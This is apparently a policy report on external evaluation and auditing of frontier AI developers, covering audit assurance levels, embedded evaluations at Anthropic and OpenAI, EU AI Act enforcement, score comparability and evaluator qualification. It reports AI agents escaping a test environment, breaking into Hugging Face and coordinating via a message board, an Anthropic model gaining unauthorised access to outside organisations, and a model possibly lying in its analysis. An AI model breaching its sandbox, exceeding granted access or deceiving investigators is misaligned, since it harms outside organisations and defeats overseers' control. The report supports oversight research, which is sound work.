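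| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
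| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. For example, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company has deployed. Neither level is likely to expose fraud. AAL-4 is for situations in which nobody can safely assume good faith, such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

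Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. The costs are loose estimates, and the scale draws on auditing in other industries because there is almost no record of AI audits above the lowest level. The scale is useful mainly because an auditor who uses it has to state what the audit could not have found. In their example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports finding no evidence, during three weeks of API access, that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, which is a much narrower claim than that the model is safe.

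### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that its staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout.

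Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that testers with employee-like access find weaknesses that remote testers would probably miss.

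It is weaker evidence about how secure Anthropic is overall. One person examined part of the system once, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account mentions no assessment of what Anthropic does after a monitor raises an alarm. That response matters because detecting a problem is of little use if nobody acts on it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

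The parties agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The team also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

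The visit was planned for two days. For most of the work on the early drafts, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way are a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the team pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a further, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI chose these using a broader criterion, whether an agent had used the message board where agents coordinated. According to the final report, about 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

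METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as it received more data. The evaluators, the incident and the seven questions stayed the same, so the revisions are unusually direct evidence that access changes findings.

The team also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's infrastructure for data itself. It could request more data, and it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

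Both engagements are hard to place on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The evaluators saw information that an AAL-1 auditor would never see, but they stayed no longer than one would and examined only a small part of the company.

More embedded work has followed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control.

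### Proposals for a standard arrangement

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded evaluation into seven questions. They focus on risks from a developer's internal use of AI, but most of the questions apply to any embedded evaluation.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
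| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with flexible reviews as a stopgap |
| When should reviews take place? | At the developer's choice, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Until continuous work is feasible, periodically and after serious incidents or major changes |
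| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What should evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the oversight body, and eventually government |

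A developer that refuses a request for access would have to tell the evaluator why. It would also publish a response to each report, saying which recommendations it intends to adopt.

In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum sets out five minimum conditions for external evaluation. Several organisations with different expertise should carry out evaluations at the same time. They must be independent of the developer and open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, when their conclusions are unflattering. They also need the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including physical spaces and candid one-on-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

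Apollo Research starts from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or refute. It is concerned that embedded evaluations will achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

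- Training did not reward it for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

An evaluator can work out what access it needs from each claim it has to check. For example, checking the claim about training requires access to training environments and records, while checking the claim about internal use requires logs of what the company's agents have done.

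### Duration, publication and redaction

The proposals agree on deep access but differ in how precisely they set other terms, such as its duration. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously because developers keep changing their models, monitoring and permissions, so findings soon go out of date. They point to nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The Forum's letter sets no minimum duration. Apollo Research also argues for persistent access, but its pilot is fixed at four months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded evaluators ongoing access.

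Like the Forum, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control of what they publish and to include their evidence as well as their conclusions. The Forum would let a developer redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Charnock and colleagues would also let developers remove sensitive information, but never because a finding is unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

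OpenAI had much broader rights over the report on the Hugging Face incident. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI used this power with some restraint. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

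That statement is somewhat reassuring, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Binding limits on redaction would reduce one source of this pressure, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return would still face it.

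Apollo Research obtained an explicit right to "meta-transparency", its term for publicly explaining the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. Such a right is valuable even when findings must stay secret, because readers can still judge how much confidence an evaluation deserves.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the review, since a company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. It is also incompatible with the Forum's conditions.

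### Developers' objections

Evaluators who work on a developer's premises may learn trade secrets. They might overhear conversations unrelated to their task, and staff may tell them things the staff would not write down. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can log evaluators' activity, issue company laptops, keep evaluators away from unrelated work and make them wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under such strict rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

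Working on site can also be safer than remote access, which puts credentials at risk if the evaluator's own security is weak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test set loses its value if the developer can see it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call for safeguards for both evaluators and proprietary model data. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the test and the model can run together while each side's material stays hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage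 and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in production.

The legal objection is harder to answer. Courts can compel disclosure of what an investigator has written. A judge ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, for example. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, only the companies that take part run this risk. Evaluators can agree to warn the developer of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an evaluation always has the potential to find improprieties. They are right, but the risk is also a reason to make embedded evaluation compulsory, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

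Embedded evaluation also takes time, because developers have to vet and supervise evaluators, and evaluators have to take people off other projects. The demand on evaluators is probably the heavier burden because so few organisations can do the work. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the burdens, partly because incidents are expensive too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused great cost and delays to its research. But Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the size of the benefits or the burdens, and nobody knows whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented that incident.

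### The AI Office's workshop

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to submit proposals for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes embedded evaluation as a way to assess systemic risks, which the AI Act defines as large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the call's definition, evaluators have employee-like access "over an extended period", so METR's six days at OpenAI might not count.

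Many of the AI Office's questions concern points on which the existing proposals are vague or disagree:

- What access suits which kind of assessment? The examples include models that the company uses only internally, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.
- Should evaluators work continuously, for a fixed term or periodically?
- How can they widen the scope during an evaluation, and who settles disputes about it?
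- May they publish the terms of their engagement and the access that the company refused?
- On what grounds may a company redact or delay a report, and for how long?
- How should a report show what is missing and whether it matters?

The AI Office also asks whether embedded evaluators should meet criteria beyond the baseline for external evaluators. It will choose workshop participants based on their proposals and let them comment on a consolidated document beforehand. The European Commission describes the aim as gathering expert opinion, so the workshop will not itself create obligations.

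### Comparing reports based on different access

Suppose two evaluators test two models with the same tasks, scaffold and token budget. One has a month with a version of its model that never refuses requests, while the other has a week with the public version of its model. If only the first evaluator finds a dangerous capability, a regulator can't tell whether the models differ or whether the result is due only to the difference in access.

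Embedded evaluations make this problem worse. METR took part in three-week tests of agent monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both. The number found at each company doesn't show which has better monitoring, partly because one person did the work at Anthropic and two did it at OpenAI. A company that opens more of its systems, or answers questions more fully, will also tend to receive a longer list of faults, so ranking companies by these lists would penalize the most open ones.

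The Frontier Model Forum (2025) prefers to let developers fit the timing and depth of each assessment to the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This makes sense for a single assessment, since a narrow question rarely requires full access to the company. But the results of different assessments then rest on different evidence, and readers may not be able to correct for the differences. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* observes that developers, private evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers follow different norms about what to disclose because they have different roles and interests.

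Standard contracts would remove only some of the variation. One of the main advantages of embedded evaluators is that they can pursue unexpected findings, so two teams with identical rights will soon be looking at different things. Apollo Research's approach would partly solve this, because evaluators at different companies could investigate the same four claims in different ways and report a verdict on each. A regulator could then compare the verdicts, provided the evaluators agreed on how much evidence they need to accept a claim.

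## What inconsistent results do to enforcement

A regulator that acts on one evaluator's result has to defend that result if the developer has a different one. The European Union may be among the first to face this problem, because its law requires model evaluation and it can fine developers who neglect it.

### How a test result becomes evidence

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Developers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Article 55 sets no score above which a model counts as too dangerous, and it doesn't require developers to use outside testers.

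That duty comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model alongside their own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. Each signatory also sets its own risk limits in a safety framework, which describes how much risk it will accept, usually in tiers, and what safeguards it would need at each tier. It then reports its assessment to the AI Office. The AI Office therefore starts with a developer's account of tests that the developer arranged, measured against a limit that the developer chose. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

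The Commission can request further documents under Article 91. *Article 92* also lets the AI Office run its own evaluations of the model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

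The European Commission can demand much broader access than evaluators have obtained by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows this access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure the model runs on and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers are doing.

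An evaluation can then lead to three kinds of action:

- **Measures.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fines.** Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to find that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently".
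- **Interim measures.** If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

None of these standards corresponds to a particular score or probability. A high score matters as evidence that the developer assessed the risk badly or did too little to reduce it, but it is not an infringement in itself, since the Act doesn't ban capable models.

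### Standardised protocols

Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but few exist. Even signatories of the Code recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

The Code only partly fills this gap. Its Appendix 3 requires rigorous tests and state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, and test it with tools like those its users will have. But the appendix doesn't specify which tasks, scaffold or token budget to use. Two evaluators with different attackers in mind could both comply with the Code and report very different scores.

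A strict reading of "standardised" would require that a recognised body has adopted the protocol and that others use it. Hardly any developer could meet that requirement, at least for agent tasks. A looser reading would require only that the developer has written the protocol down and applies it consistently, which almost any competent developer could do with a method that nobody else uses. The courts have not had time to settle the question, because the Commission's enforcement powers date only from 2 August 2026.

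The requirement to reflect the state of the art makes the strict reading harder to defend. Protocols take time to standardise and frontier models change quickly, so a budget fixed two years ago could count as standardised but fall well short of today's state of the art. The looser reading is more workable for now, but it gives the Commission little help in deciding which of two scores to believe. If the Commission accuses a developer of using the wrong protocol, the developer can reasonably ask where it should have found the right one.

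### The exemption for developers who find no evaluator

Signatories to the Code may go without an external evaluation if they search early but fail to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Signatories must also promptly notify any evaluators they have identified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify how.

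With so few evaluators available, a developer could easily need this exemption in good faith. How often that happens will depend on what "adequately qualified" means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on that question. The AI Office can at least check the exemption by using documents to confirm that a call was open for 20 business days.

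### The exemption for similarly safe models

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment that was reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

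To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
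3. The developer knows of no other difference between the models, and has no other reason to think, that the new one is materially riskier.

The exemption is sensible in principle because testing every minor update or cheaper version of an assessed model would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer runs the benchmarks itself, and the second condition works only if the two sets of scores are comparable.

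Suppose a developer tested the reference model last year with a large token budget and now tests the new model with a small one. On a benchmark where scores depend heavily on the budget, the new model could get the same score as the reference model and still be considerably more capable. Testing both with the same small budget wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would hide the new model's larger gains from extra tokens.

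Random error can also have the opposite effect, denying the exemption to models that deserve it. If two models have exactly equal ability and five benchmarks have independent random errors, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring below the reference on each benchmark, but only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of doing so on all five. Without some allowance for error, deserving models would almost never qualify. But the Code also tells signatories to handle uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which means the new model should score comfortably lower than the reference. The Code doesn't specify the size of the allowance or the safety margin.

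Since the exemption removes the external evaluation, a bad comparison may go unnoticed outside the company. The Code has some protection against this. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. The text also seems to rule out long chains of comparison, because a reference model released since the Code must itself have gone through the full process. A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it is usually meant to beat everything the company has already released, so the main risk is with models that the developer presents as minor updates.

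### A threshold of 50 and two scores

In a made-up case, a developer has decided that its model needs stronger safeguards if it scores more than 50 on a test of cyberattack skills. Evaluator A reports 44 and evaluator B reports 57. Each result has a standard error of 4, the typical size of the error due to chance.

A regulator who sees only B's report and considers only chance would find the score (57 − 50) / 4 = 1.75 standard errors above the threshold. Under a normal distribution, the probability that the true score exceeds 50 would then be about 96%.

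Now suppose that scores also vary between competent evaluators, with a standard deviation of 8, because they use different scaffolds, budgets and scoring rules. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9. B's score is now 0.78 standard deviations above the threshold, and the probability falls to about 78%.

| Evidence before the regulator | Probability of exceeding 50, chance error only | Probability with differences between evaluators |
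|---|---|---|
| A's score of 44 | 7% | 25% |
| B's score of 57 | 96% | 78% |
| Both, with an average of 50.5 | 57% | 53% |

The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent, and that the regulator has no prior information about the model. The "true score" is the average of the scores that all competent evaluators would report. If they all failed to bring out the model's full ability, its real ability would be higher than any figure in the example.

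The 8-point spread is illustrative, but it is not unreasonably large given how far a change of scaffold alone can move a score. The gap between A and B also suggests that more than chance separates them. Their scores would differ by 13 or more points about 2% of the time through chance alone, but about 30% of the time with the additional spread.

If B ran the test a hundred times as often, its standard error would fall from 4 to 0.4, but the probability would rise only from 78% to 81%, because repeating one protocol doesn't show how far it differs from everyone else's. An average of 57 from five independent evaluators would bring the probability back to 96%, as would a score of about 66 from a single evaluator. If common methods cut the spread between evaluators from 8 points to 3, B's original score would give a probability of 92%.

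### Disputed findings

A developer facing a fine would present A's report and attack B's. B had to make dozens of choices and could have made most of them differently, so the developer would have plenty to challenge. It could also argue that relying on a competent evaluator who reported 44 wasn't negligent.

The procedure gives the developer several chances to make this case. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. On request, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, under strict confidentiality terms. If the file contains B's prompts, transcripts and settings, the lawyers and experts can check them line by line. The developer can also challenge the independence of the Commission's experts. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice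 of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

These are proper safeguards, but they include no obvious way to find out who is right. The minimum reply period is about 15 business days, shorter than the 20 that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer given the minimum might not have time to commission a thorough new test, though the Commission can allow longer.

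The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the same regulation, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). By the end of a long case, the methods of the original test may look primitive and the developer may have retired the model, so the evidence may have to come from whatever records the evaluators kept.

The European Commission would still face such disputes if it tested the model itself. Its team may get a higher score than the developer's evaluator because it has deeper access, a better scaffold or more time. The developer could then say that it was being punished for failing to match a test that no evaluator could have run for it. The Commission's implementing regulation may also make experienced testers harder to find. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts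 the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many established evaluators have such contracts.

### Unequal treatment and lenient evaluators

Two developers with identical models could face different consequences because one hired A and the other hired B. A model with a true score of 45, below the threshold of 50, has an 11% probability of a reported score above 50 from chance alone. Differences between evaluators raise this to 29%. Its developer might delay a release or weaken a useful product unnecessarily, while a competitor with a less demanding evaluator releases a more dangerous model.

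Developers would also have a reason to seek out less demanding evaluators. Suppose the results of three evaluators differ with a standard deviation of 8, and a company knows which one tends to report the lowest scores. If it always picked that evaluator, its scores would average almost 7 points lower than if it chose at random. A model with a true score of 56 would typically score about 49, just under the threshold.

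This argument is about incentives and doesn't accuse any company of doing so. It can also happen unintentionally, since a company that prefers quick, cheap evaluators may end up with small budgets and simple scaffolds, which tend to produce low scores. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation is supposed to prevent this, but to enforce it, the AI Office would have to show that a better method would have found more.

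### Caution by the regulator

A regulator that expects to be challenged in court may act only when it is very sure. If it wants to be 95% sure that a model's true score exceeds 50, and chance is the only source of error, it can act on a measured score of about 57. Once the spread between evaluators is included, it would have to wait for a score of about 65. The developer's stated threshold would still be 50, but the regulator would not act on many models above it.

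The AI Office also has limited capacity for technical disputes. In 2025, the independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the Office had exceptional but few staff, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

But uncertainty can also justify action. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one. A regulator that wants to minimise expected harm should then act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If chance is the only source of error, A's score of 44 implies a 7% probability of danger, and the regulator can let the model through. Allowing for differences between evaluators raises that probability to 25%, so the regulator should step in even though A's score is below the threshold.

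The Code's signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle where the data isn't yet good enough for a complete assessment. Precaution is a good reason to ask for more safeguards or another test, but it is a poor basis for a fine, because the Commission must find that a developer did something wrong, and a 25% probability of danger doesn't show that.

### Acting on process instead of scores

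Perhaps a regulator doesn't need comparable scores, because it can punish developers for not following the proper process. The AI Act gives this argument a lot of support. Article 101 makes it a separate offence to supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, to ignore a request for documents or to refuse the Commission access to a model. A developer that did no adversarial testing, or kept no record of it, would violate Article 55 regardless of its model's score.

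Many commitments in the Code are similarly easy to check. The AI Office can find out from contracts, emails and logs whether a developer appointed an external evaluator, how long the evaluator had, and whether the company analysed the evaluator's prompts without permission. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not automatically an infringement of the Act, but a signatory that does so loses its simplest way of showing that it complied. The Commission can pursue cases like these now, before the science of evaluation matures.

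The argument works less well for rules about quality. A regulator usually has to compare results to decide whether a developer used "state-of-the-art elicitation", gave "adequate" access or released a "similarly safe" model, even though these sound like questions of process. Suppose a developer's evaluator uses a basic scaffold and reports a score of 44. The best evidence of poor elicitation would be a second evaluator's score of 57 on the same model with a better scaffold, but the developer would reply that the second evaluator was measuring something else.

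Process rules also don't help when a developer follows them all and still releases a dangerous model. In the example, the developer that hired A may have given it full access and ample time, and published every detail. If B is right, the model still needs stronger safeguards. The Commission can request them under the provision on mitigation only if its own evaluation raises a serious concern, so it still has to rely on a measurement.

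Enforcing the process is therefore a sound place to start and could make later disputes easier to resolve. If the Commission insists on seeing budgets, scaffolds, scoring rules and failed runs, it will at least learn why two scores differ.

### Illinois and the US federal government

Illinois relies more on process. Its SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote in part, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. Every year they must also hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

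An auditor of this kind mainly checks whether the company has met its obligations, not how dangerous its model is. Two auditors who read the same documents should agree more often than two evaluators who build their own cyberattack tests. The audit also happens every year, whereas the Commission can evaluate a model only when it has a compliance question or a systemic risk to investigate. But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the requirements it covers. If a company's framework promises strong safeguards above a certain level of capability, an auditor may confirm that the company ran its chosen test and followed the result. The auditor could reasonably decide that it isn't their job to answer the harder question of whether another test would have put the model above that level.

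The US federal government has taken a less formal approach. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The article calls this a licensing system in practice.

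A single government tester could apply one method to every company, which would avoid the problem of A and B, and could act much faster than the Commission. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published methods and thresholds, outsiders can't check whether companies with similar results receive similar treatment. Disagreements between evaluators might also influence a decision without anyone outside the government knowing, whereas the European procedure exposes them but leads to long disputes.

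### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers.

In these requests, the AI Office asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", Virkkunen said in a speech on 14 October quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). She again named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

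The inquiries follow two incidents last summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

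So far, the public legal argument is about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers think this exemption covers what happens during a company's tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Neither side appears to be relying on a disputed test score.

The AI Office's questions about external evaluation are not public either. If the Office wants to know whether the companies hired outside evaluators and gave them enough access, it can find the answer in contracts and reports. The Commission would find it much harder to establish that a competent evaluator should have discovered the danger beforehand, because it would first have to decide what a competent evaluation includes.

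## Deciding who is qualified to evaluate

A regulator can set conditions for who tests models before it knows how evaluators should test them. It can examine an organisation's staff, past work, finances and security without settling which scaffold or token budget is right. The European Union and California have both begun this way.

### What the Code asks for

Signatories of the Code of Practice have to bring in evaluators who are "adequately qualified" and independent, unless an exemption applies. The European Commission says evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to evaluate a model for systemic risk. They should also be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

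Few people have both the subject expertise and the technical skills to evaluate a model. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, but may not notice that a poor scaffold is holding the model back. A machine-learning engineer might notice the scaffold but miss a mistake in the laboratory instructions that would make the procedure fail. A regulator therefore has to assess teams rather than individuals, and do so separately for each risk, because a team that is excellent at detecting scheming may know nothing about pathogens.

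A developer can influence an evaluator by appointing some of its directors, providing most of its income, or choosing its prompts and editing its findings. An evaluator that avoids all of these can still depend on developers, since even a nonprofit that takes no money from them needs their permission to test unreleased models.

### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the criteria. According to the European Commission's call, the AI Office would choose participants for their experience with in-depth evaluations, such as red teaming and uplift studies, or for influential work on AI governance. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the office presented its proposal.

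The European Commission reports that the feedback was positive but that participants had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

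Financial independence is hard to score because there is no obvious point at which an evaluator earns too much from one developer. An evaluator that gets 10% of its income from a company can afford to lose that client, while one that gets 60% might have to lay off staff. A limit of 30% would be easy to apply, but an evaluator that gets 20% of its income from each of five developers would pass and still depend entirely on the industry it tests.

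How the scores are combined matters as much as the criteria. Suppose evaluator X gets 5 out of 5 for expertise, 5 for evaluation skills and 1 for independence, because a developer owns a large share of it. Evaluator Y gets 3, 3 and 4. X has the higher average, 3.7 against 3.3, so a regulator that used averages would prefer X despite its serious conflict of interest. A minimum score of 3 on every criterion would exclude X and admit Y. Separate minimums seem better, because an evaluator's skill doesn't make up for having a reason to hide bad results.

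The choice of workshop participants could also affect the criteria. Experienced evaluators know best what good work requires, but they are also likely to do well under a system that rewards experience. Organisations hoping to enter the field would have found it harder to get into the workshop.

The scoring system is meant for evaluators that developers hire under the Code. The European Commission's call excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for experts the Commission appoints to run its own evaluations. The AI Act covers those requirements separately. An evaluator might therefore be independent enough for a developer's evaluation but not for the Commission's. If the two evaluations disagreed, the developer could point out that its evaluator had also met an official standard.

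### What screening can and can't do for comparability

Screening evaluators should remove some bad results, such as those from teams that can't build a working scaffold, but it does much less to reduce disagreements between competent teams.

In the earlier example, evaluator B's score of 57 gave a 78% probability that the model was above the threshold of 50. If weaker evaluators increased the spread between evaluators from 8 points to 12 without screening, the probability would be 71%. Screening would then add 7 percentage points, half as much as the common methods added in that example. Evaluator A, who reported 44, could be on the same approved list as evaluator B. The figures are invented, but they show why a regulator shouldn't expect a list of approved evaluators to produce comparable results.

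### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess a model's risks and identify suitable methods, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons including misleading applications, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

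Applicants have to state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, which gives the agency something specific to judge. But two applicants could propose different methods and both be approved. The law tells the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, partly for comparability. After their first year, IVOs must also report annually on their standards and methods, so the agency can at least see how they differ.

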